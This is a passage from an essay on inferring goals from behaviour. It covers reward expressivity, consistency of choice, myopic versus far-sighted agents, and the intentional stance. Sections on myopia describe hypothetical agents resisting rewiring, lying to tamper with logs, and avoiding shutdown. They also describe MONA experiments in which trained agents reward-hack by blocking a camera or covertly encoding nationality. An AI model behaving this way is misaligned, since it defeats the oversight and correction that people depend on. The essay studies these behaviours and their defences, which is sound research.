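| LR | *a* + *d* | yes |
| RL | *b* + *c* | yes |
| LL | *a* + *c* | no |
| RR | *b* + *d* | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones. If LR and RL are both optimal, LL and RR must be optimal too. Changing the discount factor doesn't change this, because it only rescales the rewards in the second room.

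The correct button in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first, and the reward can't take that into account. If a light in the second room showed which button the agent had pressed earlier, the light would be part of the state and a Markov reward could express the task. Abel and colleagues give a larger example, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever one it chooses. A reward for moving right from one square can't depend on how the agent left the previous square.

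The restriction matters for explaining behaviour as well as for designing it. Suppose an agent presses a random button in the first room and always presses the other one in the second. Over many runs, LR and RL each occur half the time, and LL and RR never occur. The only Markov rewards that fit this behaviour make all four sequences equally good, so they can't explain why the agent never presses the same button twice, whereas a reward on histories can.

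Abel and colleagues describe one less interesting failure of expression: no reward can favour one policy over another if the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches, as with the two policies that both produced LR in the earlier two-step example. A Markov reward can still make any one chosen policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. As Armstrong and Mindermann's second pair showed, this can be done by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each state. Markov rewards can fail when a task has several acceptable policies or a ranking of policies, or when the agent's behaviour depends on something it has to remember.

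To see how common the limits are, the researchers generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward existed for each. They drew 200 sets of acceptable policies for every setting they tested. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no such reward, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The researchers also tried a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each is worth more than every unacceptable one. In the two rooms, a task that forbids only RR meets this standard, because a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R gives totals of 2 for LL, 1 for LR and RL, and 0 for RR. It fails the strict standard, because making the three acceptable patterns equally good would make RR just as good. More tasks met the looser standard, but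 some still failed it.

Abel and colleagues proved their main result by counterexample. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three classes of task: those with several objectives, those where the designer cares about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

So a researcher can sometimes disprove a claim that an agent maximises a reward over a given list of states. But the result depends on the list, and adding a light to the second room would reverse it.

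### Choices that look inconsistent

Philosophers and economists found the same problem in choices that involve no travel and hardly any time. Economists had long treated internal consistency as a basic test of rational choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) called this idea "essentially confused" and argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

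In one of his examples, as told in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Between the two apples, you take the small one, because it would be rude to take the big one. Your choices run in a circle, like the academic's contracts in the dean's office, but only because you were being polite.

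An observer who knows only which fruit you took will conclude that your preferences are intransitive, but one who also knows about the politeness will not. The choices are the same in both cases, so the inconsistency can't lie in the choices alone. Two statements can contradict each other by themselves, but taking one piece of fruit on Monday and another on Tuesday is inconsistent only if we assume that you were trying to do the same thing both times.

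Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how economists can still test choices for consistency by making the test conditional on a norm. A polite guest might never take the largest slice of cake, but take the largest of the rest. Offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one; offered a large one as well, he takes the medium one. Adding a slice he doesn't take has changed his choice between the other two, which the usual tests count as a failure. If we first remove the slice that politeness forbids, both choices fit a simple preference for more cake. A guest who took the smallest of three slices would still fail this revised test. But somebody has to supply the norm, as Sen had said.

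### Broome's rule

The usual defence of the polite guest is to describe the outcomes more fully. Taking a big apple and leaving a friend the small one is a different outcome from taking a big apple and leaving her an orange. Philosophers call this fine individuation, or reindividuation, and John Broome worried that, without limits, it could make any pattern of preferences count as consistent.

His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. If home counts as one outcome, his preferences go round in a circle. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are separate outcomes, he has an ordinary ranking:

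home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice.

The same redescription works for every agent, not only for those who, like Maurice, seem reasonable. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the general method. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We can split A into "A when the alternative is B", ranked at the top, and "A when the alternative is C", ranked at the bottom, which removes the cycle. Since this works whatever A, B and C are, transitivity no longer rules out any preferences.

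Broome's remedy was to count two outcomes as separate if and only if they differ in a way that would make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If it really is cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, then Maurice has a justifier and may count staying at home in that case as a separate outcome. A difference in when the leaves rustled is not a justifier. Broome also describes a nearly equivalent version, which lets people split outcomes however they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that no justifier separates.

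He used the rule in an argument about David Hume's view that reason does not tell people what to want. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes an extreme Humean, who thinks that no preferences are irrational, from a moderate one, who thinks that any single preference is acceptable but some combinations are not. Most decision theorists are moderates. Broome argued that this position is unstable. Without a rule about outcomes, any combination of preferences over things people can choose counts as rational, so the moderate becomes an extreme Humean. A moderate who adopts the rule stops being a Humean, because it makes some single preferences irrational, such as preferring one of two outcomes that differ only in the rustling of leaves.

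### Applying the rule from behaviour alone

Broome's rule asks whether a preference would be rational, which is a question about reasons. Behaviour doesn't answer it, and Mamou has an example that shows why. Mauricette makes exactly the same choices as Maurice: home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, mountaineering over home. Her reasons are different. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Maurice's ranking treats home as two outcomes, whereas Mauricette's treats Rome as two:

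Rome without homesickness, mountaineering, home, Rome with homesickness.

An observer who records only the three choices can't tell which ranking is right, so they don't know whether the possible justifier to assess is cowardice or homesickness.

Observing more behaviour might help. Suppose Maurice and Mauricette can each choose which pair of options to face. Both would choose home over Rome, and mountaineering over home. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above mountaineering, so he should ask for the pair of home and Rome. Mauricette ranks mountaineering above home, so she should ask for the pair of home and mountaineering. But Maurice might think it cowardly to pick the pair without mountaineering, in which case he would ask for the same pair as Mauricette. The observer still needs to know what Maurice considers cowardly to decide what counts as part of the outcome.

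James Dreier thought a moderate Humean could manage without Broome's rule. He complained in *Rational Preference* (1996) that decision theory has plenty of theorems but no agreed interpretation. He was willing to let agents individuate outcomes finely, and he looked for the missing constraint in preferences that nobody can act on. If Maurice's ranking is genuine, he must prefer home-when-Rome-is-the-alternative to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the alternative. But he can ask himself whether he would rather stay at home than climb if staying involved no cowardice. His preferences are transitive if he would, and irrational if he wouldn't or if he simply hadn't noticed the circle and doesn't care about the alternatives.

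This gives the axioms some content again, but a strict behaviourist can't use it because it requires knowing what Maurice imagines. It may also be too lenient. Filipović describes an investor called Herb who only wants a high return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. Herb could sincerely report all the imagined preferences that Dreier asks for and so pass the test, although his preferences are still circular and do nothing for his returns.

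Mamou's own reply is that decision theory was never meant to choose how a decision is described, which is a question for a separate theory. Decision theory assumes from the start that the outcomes include everything relevant to the agent, and only then tests whether the preferences are consistent. This is a fair account of how decision theorists work in practice, and it explains why the axioms seem so much stricter in a textbook, where the outcomes have already been specified, than they do here. Filipović objects that this reply doesn't deal with Herb, who considers the alternative on offer highly relevant. If the agent's interests determine both what the outcomes are and how to rank them, there is little chance of catching an inconsistency.

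Filipović isn't satisfied with Broome's rule either. Suppose Maurice would spend his holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a justifier without first deciding whether it is reasonable for him to care about it, which the rule was supposed to help settle. Money pumps can't settle it, because they assume that the right outcomes are goods people can buy and sell. Filipović suggests giving up the idea that transitivity binds everyone in every setting. It could apply to Herb, who is buying shares for their returns, but not to Maurice.

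That suggestion fits the way people judge the traveller. If she is trying to live in the best city she can afford, she has made a mistake, because returning to San Francisco with a sunburn is the same outcome as before and she is $150 poorer. If she is a nurse or a tourist, she can take the same route and pay the same fares without making a mistake.

Under Broome's rule, the twitching robot still counts as optimal, but for a different reason. Presumably nobody has a reason to prefer one pattern of twitches to another, so the rule counts all the patterns as a single outcome. The indicator function is then unavailable, but an agent with only one possible outcome can't choose badly. To show that the robot made a mistake, an observer would need something like the traveller's fares, such as battery charge that the robot wastes but would rather keep, and nothing in its twitching suggests that it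 has such a preference.

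## Redescribing a short-sighted agent as one with long-term preferences

Suppose an agent's only preference is to tell the truth now. It makes a true statement whenever it can and gives no weight to what happens afterwards, including whether it ever gets to speak again. This agent seems to have no long-term preferences, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that it technically has a preference about how every atom in the universe will be arranged at midnight on 1 January 2050. He made this point in the comments on his essay about corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals.

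The argument uses the reversibility of physics, which Ngo had also considered. If the laws are reversible, only one past could have led to the exact state of the world in 2050. Someone who knew that state could, in principle, run the laws backwards and find out whether the agent told the truth this afternoon. Every possible arrangement of atoms in 2050 therefore follows from the agent either telling the truth or lying, so an agent that prefers to tell the truth this afternoon also prefers the arrangements that follow from doing so.

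Byrnes regarded this as a technicality. A spoken sentence disturbs the air, warms the walls slightly and changes a listener's brain, and after two decades these effects will have spread across an enormous number of particles. Someone comparing two arrangements of those particles in 2050 could not tell which one the agent preferred.

### A world with eight states

The argument also works in a world with only eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Just after the agent has spoken, states 4 to 7 mean that it told the truth and states 0 to 3 mean that it lied. From then on the world runs by itself. At each tick, state *x* moves to 3*x* + 1 modulo 8 (the remainder after dividing by 8). State 6, for example, moves to state 3, because 3 × 6 + 1 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 3.

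| Just after speaking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tick later | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Two ticks later | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After one tick, the four truthful states move to 5, 0, 3 and 6. A utility function that assigns 1 to those states at the later tick, and 0 to the other four, therefore ranks the agent's choices exactly as its preference for truth does. For example, if the agent can bring about state 6 by telling the truth or state 2 by lying, it chooses 6. Since 6 moves to 3 and 2 moves to 7, this choice can also be described as choosing 3 over 7 one tick later.

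We find the utility of any later state by running the rule backwards and checking whether the agent told the truth. Here the state before *y* was 3(*y* − 1) modulo 8, so a later state of 3 came from 6, which means the agent told the truth.

In binary, the eight states are 000 to 111. Just after the agent speaks, the first digit is 1 if it told the truth and 0 if it lied. One tick later, the favoured states are those with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110). An observer now needs all three digits to know whether the agent told the truth, since any two give no information about it. The same thing happens in the real world on a vastly larger scale.

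The set of favoured states also depends on the date. After two ticks it is 0 to 3, the same four states that indicated a lie just after the agent spoke. We can still describe the set briefly for any date as the states that follow from the agent telling the truth, but this description refers to the past. Without running the laws backwards, we would have to list the favoured states or find some other pattern in them.

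### What the translation needs

The translation works exactly only in a closed, deterministic and reversible world.

Suppose first that the world isn't reversible, and that each state *x* moves to 2*x* modulo 8. States 2 and 6 then both move to 4. Every other pair of states that differ by 4 also moves to a single state, so each state that can occur one tick later could have come from either a truth or a lie. No utility function over later states can therefore favour telling the truth.

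Randomness weakens the translation less. Suppose the world follows the original rule 90% of the time and otherwise jumps to one of the eight states at random. Telling the truth leads to a favoured state with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and lying does so with probability 0.05. An agent that maximises the expected utility of the later state still tells the truth. However, we can no longer be certain from the later state what the agent did, because one lie in twenty ends in a favoured state. If the world always jumped at random, truths and lies would lead to favoured states equally often and the translation would fail.

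The world must also be closed, so that nothing outside the state can change it. Suppose someone outside can add 4 to the state after the first tick. Telling the truth in state 6 leads to state 3 if nobody interferes. Lying in state 2 leads to state 7, which the outsider can change to 7 + 4 − 8 = 3. State 3 then no longer shows whether the agent told the truth. The outsider may be the agent itself, if our description of the state leaves out the agent's memory and later decisions.

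In practice, then, the state in 2050 has to include every particle that the agent's words affected, even light that has since left the Earth. A coarser description, such as a list of where everyone lives and how much money they have, will rarely show whether an agent told the truth on a particular afternoon. The translation therefore needs outcomes described in even more detail than those that let the sunburnt traveller count as coherent.

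### Copying the rule and adding up truths

So far the agent has spoken only once. If it speaks many times, it would be a mistake to redescribe it as an agent that wants to have told as many truths as possible by 2050, because the two agents behave differently. Suppose each can either tell one truth and then be shut down, or tell one lie and then ten truths.

| What counts | One truth, then shutdown | One lie, then ten truths |
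|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth now | 1 | 0 |
| Number of truths by 2050 | 1 | 10 |
| Minus the number of avoidable lies by 2050 | 0 | −1 |

The myopic agent tells the truth and is shut down. The truth-maximiser lies, because lying now lets it tell ten truths later. A long-term utility function that fits the myopic agent must copy its rule, "tell the truth now if you can", and lower the score each time the agent breaks it. The last row of the table does this, using penalties instead of rewards for the same reason as in the earlier example of episodes that end early.

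A preference for minimising the number of lies would not fit the agent's behaviour either. Suppose the agent can either tell the truth now and then be forced to tell ten lies, or lie now and then stay silent. An agent that minimises lies would choose the single lie, but the myopic agent tells the truth because it gives no weight to the ten later lies. The penalty must therefore apply only to avoidable lies, since only those break the rule.

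One critic of myopic training gave a general recipe for this kind of translation, which doesn't need reversible physics. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the score that a myopic agent gives to action *a* in state *s*. A far-sighted agent will choose the same actions if it receives the reward

*R* = *M*(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the highest *M* available in the next state).

If a truth scores 1, a lie scores 0 and there is no discounting, telling one truth and then being shut down earns 1, because nothing is available afterwards. If the agent instead lies and then tells ten truths, the lie earns 0 − 1 = −1, because a truth is available at the next step. Each of the first nine truths earns 1 − 1 = 0, and the last earns 1. The total is 0, so the far-sighted agent also prefers to tell one truth and be shut down. Subtracting the next step's best score removes any benefit from reaching a position where the agent can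 tell more truths.

The mistake of adding up short-sighted scores also occurs in machine learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines systems that treat a state's value, meaning the reward it is likely to lead to, as a reward in itself. Its central example has three states, which we can picture as a waiting room, a toll gate and a treasury. Suppose an agent that tries to leave the waiting room has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step. It then loses 1 point at the gate, gains 20 at the treasury and returns to the waiting room. It could also stay at the gate and keep losing points. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns 19 points every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

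If we set the waiting room's value to 0, the gate's value is about 18.6 and the treasury's is about 19.8. A myopic agent that always moves to the state with the highest value correctly goes from the gate to the treasury. An agent that adds up these values over time stays at the gate, because it collects 18.6 per step there and would average about 0.38 per step by going round. Under the real reward, it loses 1 point per step forever, which is the worst possible result.

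Marklund and colleagues proved that a common way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this confusion if people choose partly based on what they expect to happen afterwards. They also found that mixing even a little of the value into the reward can trap the agent at the gate, if the treasury's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

### The twitching robot and the twitch-maximiser

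The twitching robot differs from a twitch-maximiser in the same way, as the low-battery example showed. In a reversible world, we can describe both machines as having preferences about the arrangement of atoms in 2050. The maximiser prefers arrangements that follow from as many twitches as possible, while the twitching robot prefers those that follow from whatever its policy makes it do, including lying still when its battery is flat.

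The two robots also behave differently when someone tries to change them. Suppose that after a robot's next twitch, a technician will rewire it to spin, unless it first spends one step locking the door. Its battery will last 50 more steps. The twitch-maximiser locks the door and twitches 49 times, because otherwise it would twitch only once. The ordinary robot twitches, lets the technician in and spins from then on. A long-term utility function that fits the ordinary robot must therefore favour twitching before the rewiring and spinning afterwards, because a robot maximising a function that favoured twitching throughout would lock the door.

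Byrnes noted that if we know an agent is very good at shaping the world ten years from now, we can predict a lot about it without knowing what it wants. For instance, it will probably try to gain power, since power is useful for most purposes. We can't make that prediction from the twitching robot's technical preference about 2050, which we can only work out from its behaviour.

### The logbook

Preferences about the past don't always need a complete description of every atom. One commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined a world where someone records every event in a logbook as it happens. An agent that cares about its whole history could then be described as caring only about what is written in the book at some later date. The book serves the same purpose as the extra bit in the example of the author and her readers.

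Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If the agent can tamper with the logbook, it will, and it will look very much like an agent pursuing a goal. If the logbook is perfect and nobody can tamper with it, the agent cares about what happened, and the logbook is just part of how its designers gave it that preference. In that case, it makes little sense to say that the agent cares about the state of the world at a later date.

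Suppose the logbook lists avoidable lies, and the agent loses a point for each one listed in 2050. There is a 10% chance that a clerk will enter a lie the agent never told. If the agent lies to a guard, it can get into the log room, erase the entry for that lie and correct any mistake by the clerk. The agent would lose 0.1 points on average by telling the guard the truth and none by lying, so it lies. The myopic truth-teller would have told the guard the truth.

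With a perfect logbook, the clerk makes no mistakes and nobody can erase anything. Lying would lose the agent a full point and telling the truth would lose it nothing, so it tells the truth, as the myopic agent does. In intermediate cases, the better choice depends on the odds. If the agent's attempt to alter the book fails one time in five, lying loses 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 points on average, because a failed attempt leaves both the lie and the risk of a mistake in the book. Telling the truth loses only 0.1 points, so it is better.

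The commenter thought that the real world is closer to the perfect case, because it contains too many records for anyone to secretly change them all consistently. That is a good reason to expect honesty from an agent with limited abilities, but honesty would become less likely as the agent got better at finding and altering records.

The state of a closed and reversible world contains a complete record of its past. An agent that lies can scatter the evidence but cannot destroy it, because lying and telling the truth never lead to the same state. The preference Byrnes described is therefore safe from tampering, but only because it concerns every particle, and no designer could build a machine that checks them all.

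### Kinds of short-sightedness

The truth-teller considers only its current action, but people also call agents myopic when they look only a few steps ahead, care only about the current episode, or discount the future steeply. These agents can behave very differently. Suppose an agent at the start of a ten-step episode can choose either 1 point now, 3 points at the next step, or 100 points five steps from now.

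| What the agent considers | Its choice | If the last prize is 1,000 | If it is 1,000 and the episode ends in three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action only | 1 now | 1 now | 1 now |
| Current and next step | 3 next step | 3 next step | 3 next step |
| Current episode | 100 later | 1,000 later | 3 next step |
| Everything, with γ = 0.3 | 1 now | 1,000 later | 1,000 later |

For an agent that considers only the current action, the long-term utility function has to copy its rule, as it did for the truth-teller.

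An agent with a fixed short horizon needs the same treatment, but its horizon also moves forward with each step. It might give up 1 point now because it expects 3 at the next step, then give up the 3 because a new offer promises 4 one step later. At the first step, it wrongly predicted what it would do at the second. A utility function that fits this agent has to match what it actually does, not what it planned. Byrnes suggested that an agent with preferences about the world five seconds from now would look much less goal-directed than one with preferences about the world in ten years, especially if the first agent's preferences changed every five seconds.

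An agent that cares about the current episode already has a utility function that is long-term within that episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses the button every time. Over ten episodes it gains 10 points and loses 90, for a total of −80, when never pressing the button would have left it at 0. Its behaviour therefore fits a utility function that rewards pressing the button in each episode, but not one that adds up points across episodes.

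Language model training is usually short-sighted only in that the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after the episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all reinforcement learning frameworks for large language models use γ = 1, which means no discounting within an episode. The model often receives a single reward at the end, for instance for a correct answer, and this reward counts in full for the first word as well as the last, so the model has a reason to plan throughout its answer.

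Steep discounting is different because a discounted sum of rewards is already a utility function over whole histories, so it needs no translation. Later rewards have small weights, but a large enough reward can make up for that, as the 1,000 points do in the table. Suppose an agent maximises the discounted number of truths it tells, with γ = 0.4. One truth now is worth 1, and even an endless series of later truths is worth only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67, so the agent never lies in order to tell more truths later. But if one of two true sentences would lead to its shutdown, it will choose the other so that it can go on telling truths. The agent that cares only about telling the truth now is indifferent between them.

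Discounting also gives an agent a reason to hurry. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that discounting during training can make language models reason more briefly, but that discounting too heavily favours short answers even when they are less likely to be right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time if it writes 1,000 words and always right if it writes 2,000, and it gets 1 point for a correct answer at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9999 per word, the short answer is worth about 0.72 and the long one about 0.82, so the model does better by writing the long one. With γ = 0.999, they are worth about 0.29 and 0.14, so it does better by writing the short one.

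None of these kinds of myopia implies a poor memory. The essay *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes not looking ahead from not remembering the past. A weather forecaster may use a century of records to predict tomorrow's rain and still be myopic if she never distorts a forecast to make her later ones easier. A utility function that reproduces her forecasting rule must depend on all those records, even though she looks only one day ahead.

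### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted scores

We can also do the reverse and describe a far-sighted agent as a short-sighted one. If we score each action by the total reward it will eventually lead to, an agent that simply takes the highest-scoring action will behave like one that plans far ahead.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, including Shah, 2025) uses a version of this idea to make AI systems safer. It addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. The method trains an agent to consider only the reward for its next action, which is the same as setting γ = 0. Part of that reward is the approval of an overseer, who predicts how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to take useful first steps, but training gives it no reason to set up a trick that earns reward only several steps later.

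In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and has to push a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes. An honest route of 5 steps would score 0.95, while it would score 1.80 if it blocked the camera and took 20 steps. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned the trick. An agent with a one-step horizon, guided by the overseer's approval, didn't, but the trick became more common as the horizon was lengthened.

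Whether the short-sighted method works depends on where the approval comes from. In another test, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that the nationality always determined the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the wording of the rewritten version. With the short-sighted method it didn't, as long as the approval didn't depend on what happened next. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval, the model encoded the nationality again, this time in how positive the rewritten version sounded.

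At the extreme, the overseer could let each episode run to its end and use the final reward to calculate the approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method would then be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent with γ = 0 would behave like one with a long horizon, so we can't tell whether an agent that maximises only its immediate reward will block the camera unless we know how the overseer calculates that reward.

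Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, which is short-sightedness in how the agent itself makes decisions, and argues that the training may not be enough to produce the cognition. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might still carry out a multi-step trick for reasons that their training didn't create.

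Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested more realistic approval on the grid with the camera, and the agent did much worse at the task. In the data released with the original experiment, agents trained the ordinary way used the trick 91.5% of the time, while those trained with the short-sighted method and perfect approval never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with scores from models that had learned to predict whether the agent would do the task properly or cheat. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since that agent had 1,536 training steps and the original experiment used about a million. An agent that usually fails at the task has had little opportunity to learn the trick, so the result doesn't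 show whether learned approval would still prevent cheating in a more capable agent.

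## Defining goal-directedness by what best predicts behaviour

To tell a twitching robot from a dog chasing a ball by behaviour alone, we need a definition of goal-directedness that only the dog meets. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow made an influential early attempt in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They studied only an object's input (any outside event that changes the object) and output (any change the object makes in its surroundings), and ignored what was inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal was a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else, as when a dog catches a ball.

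Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that this definition lets in almost any object. For example, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall reaches a definite spatial relation to the wall. The twitching robot also qualifies, since its last twitch coincides with its battery running out. An observer may interpret either as directed to its final condition, and can likewise always find a utility function that the robot maximises.

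### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also relied on an observer's interpretation, but asked whether it helps the observer predict anything. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent would do. On this approach, a system has goals to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour better by ascribing goals to it than by using other accounts.

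Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. The go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without looking ahead. Describing that network mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes one line.

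The comparison with other accounts is essential. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show what happens without it in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They study "as-if" agency, which is whether a system behaves as if it were an agent, leaving open whether it is one. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's whole policy and looks for an environment in which that policy is optimal. The environment includes a success signal, which the system need not be able to see, and the system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once. The environment represents what the theorist takes the system to believe and want, so it need not be the real one.

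McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some such environment. Their construction resembles the repaired indicator function in that one departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. The twitching robot therefore behaves as if it believed it could succeed only by twitching exactly as it does. Being optimal for some goal thus can't distinguish agents from anything else, a result McGregor and colleagues call "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'".

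They also give an example in which beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it moves to room X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it moves to room Y, where action B would bring its first. It can't tell the rooms apart, so it should choose B, which guarantees at least one success. An observer who sees it choose B might conclude that it is sure it is in room Y, when it actually doesn't care what happens in room X because it would already have succeeded by then.

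Their framework also adds to the earlier account of policies that use chance. A forgetful agent might have to randomise, although an agent with unlimited memory never does. For example, suppose a driver needs the second of two identical motorway exits and can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he exits with probability *p* each time, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *p* = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin is better than any fixed rule here only because we have ruled out policies that use memory.

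McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works better for some systems than for others. They suspect that capturing it will require accounting for limits on what agents can compute and remember. Other researchers have tried to capture it by measuring how much attributing a goal to a system shortens the description of its behaviour.

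### Counting bits

Suppose a robot receives ten signals in a row, each indicating whether a lamp is to its left or right, and then turns left or right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories of signals. A table of the robot's policy takes one bit for each history, or 1,024 bits.

An indicator function for this robot has to record which turn earns 1 after each history, which also takes 1,024 bits. The instruction to choose whichever turn earns more takes a few more bits, so the redescription saves nothing. But if the robot always turns towards the lamp's last position, we can replace the table with "move towards the light". If that instruction takes 100 bits in some programming language, it saves 924.

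The shorter description also makes better predictions. After watching the robot in 500 of the histories, an observer can fill in only those 500 values of the indicator function, whereas "move towards the light" also predicts what the robot will do in the other 524 histories.

Very few policies allow such a saving. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than a table. So fewer than one policy in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever language we choose in advance. The claim that a robot's behaviour follows from a short goal would therefore be false for nearly all policies.

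A short description doesn't have to mention a goal, though. "Always turn left" is shorter than "move towards the light", but nobody would call a robot that always turns left goal-directed. The light-seeking robot also follows a simple rule that mentions no goal, "turn to the side where the lamp was last", so it is a borderline case like the thermostat. We therefore need to compare the best description that uses a goal with the best one that doesn't.

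### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' rule. They consider two families of hypotheses about a system. A device is a rule that turns what the system has seen and done into probabilities for its next action. An agent has a goal and usually takes a best action for that goal, but makes a mistake with some probability ε. Every hypothesis in a family gets a prior weight, and the family's probability for the observed actions is the weighted average of the probabilities its members give. If we start with even odds between the families, then

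P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* and *D* are the probabilities that the agents and the devices gave to the actions.

They tested the method in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter steers a triangle up, down, left or right. The agent family has four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it, which may be a wall, one of the balloons or nothing. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules.

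Suppose the triangle moves right 25 times along an empty row, towards a red balloon still some way ahead. Each move is the single best one for reaching that balloon. The red goal has a prior weight of 1/4, and averaging over all error rates between 0 and 1 gives a run of 25 correct moves a probability of 1/26, so *A* is at least 1/104. The device family starts with equal probabilities for the four possible moves in this situation. It gives the first move right a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on, so all 25 together have a probability of 1/3,276. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least 97%.

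The method would give the same result for a ball rolling along the same row, so it can be wrong when it is applied to a single path. More evidence can correct this. If the experimenter moved the balloon behind the ball, the ball would keep rolling, whereas an agent that wanted the balloon would turn round.

The results below are negative logarithms of *D* and *A*, so the family with the lower number predicted the path better.

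| Path | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Changing targets on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

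A gap of 6.85, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of about 940 to 1. The roundabout route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by reacting to one cell at a time. For the path that changes targets, Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a probability that falls over time. Without that option, the agent family scores 92.14 and the device family wins, so the result can depend on what kinds of agent we allow.

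The random path shows another limit of the method, which assumes that one of the two families is right. Guessing each move with a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either family, so the 92% means only that the devices did less badly than the agents.

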